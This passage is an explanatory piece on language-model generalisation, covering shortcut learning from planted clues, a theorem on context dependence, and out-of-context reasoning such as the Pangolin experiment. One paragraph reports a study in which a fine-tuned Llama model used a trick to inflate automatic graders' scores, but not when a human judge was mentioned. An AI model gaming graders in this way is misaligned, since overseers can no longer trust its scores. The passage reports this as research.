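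Both models became almost perfect on expressions like those in training. The table shows their accuracy when the working was longer than the training data's limit of 595 tokens.

| Length relative to the training limit | Current subtask only | All the working |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
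| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The researchers planted misleading clues to find out what the second model had learned instead. In one experiment, a number from an early step always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The accuracy of the model that saw all the working fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The other model could not see the clue and scored 87.3%. Across six such experiments, the model with all the working scored between 0.3% and 14.7% once the clue became misleading, while the other scored at least 86.0%.

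Yang and colleagues also prove when such a dependence must occur. Let $x$ be the full text and $\Pi(x)$ the part that belongs to the current subtask, which contains everything needed for the answer. Let $|f|$ be the length of the shortest description of a rule $f$. Suppose that $f$ reads the full text and fits the training data, and that $g$ is the shortest rule that fits the data while reading only the subtask. The theorem is that

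$$|f| < |g| \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\Pi(x)) \neq f(x) \text{ for some training text } x.$$

In other words, the model gets a subtask right within its original text but changes its answer when it sees the subtask alone. If $f$ gave the same answer every time without the surrounding text, it would also be a rule that works from the subtask alone. That contradicts the assumption that $g$ is the shortest such rule, because $f$ is shorter.

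The theorem doesn't show how often large models learn such shortcuts, and real training does not always find the shortest rule. Hiding the surrounding text can also cause mistakes when the assumption about $\Pi(x)$ is false. For example, a coding agent that sees only the file with the delivery time cannot notice that a refund setting in another file depends on it.

### Combining facts from separate documents

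Models sometimes draw conclusions by combining facts from different training texts. *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One text stated that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and another that Pangolin replies in German. The researchers then asked the model to write Latent AI's reply to a question about the weather. A correct reply would be in German, although the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin.

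The models failed completely when trained on one version of each fact, but began to succeed when the training data included 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". When the prompt named Pangolin, they needed only one fact and did almost as well as with the facts in their context. When it named only Latent AI, they did far worse, though still better than chance. Larger models were not much better at this after the researchers adjusted for their greater skill at the same task in context.

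In a preliminary experiment, the group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a certain kind of text tricks automatic graders into giving high scores. When the model then wrote film reviews for an automatic grader, it used the trick 4% of the time. It never used the trick without that training, or when the prompt mentioned a human judge. A model can therefore learn a behaviour from text that describes it.

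Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple association may explain the Pangolin result, since the model can link the company's name to the chatbot's name, and the chatbot's name to German. The paraphrases also state the facts in different orders, so the model is trained on links that a single sentence would leave out. The result is good evidence that varied training text makes facts more usable, but it does not show that models combine arbitrary facts reliably.

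### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The simplest way to check whether a model lacks a fact is to ask for it in the form it had in the training text. GPT-4 could give nearly every date of birth, so its errors about whether a birth month was even did not come from missing facts. Writing out the date was enough to correct them.

With a strict reversal, the forward fact is in the weights, but the reverse link seems to be missing. In the early experiments, the right name was no more likely than a random one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all 16 attempts without reasoning. Trying again will not help much. The model has to reconstruct the answer from facts it can recall, as it did when it went through the list of celebrities.

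It is less clear whether a model can recover a fact it learned in another language. In Gaber and colleagues' study, models could learn a fact in one language and still be unable to answer questions about it in the other. A larger model might translate the question, recall the answer and translate it back, but the study did not test this. Rewording and reasoning cannot recover an event that happened after the training cutoff.

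Search can help in all of these cases because it puts the relevant text into the context. It also works in either direction, so a search for a film's title can find a sentence that begins with the director's name. But the model has to search for the right thing. A question about who directed a film includes the title to search for, while a change to a delivery time doesn't suggest a search for refunds.
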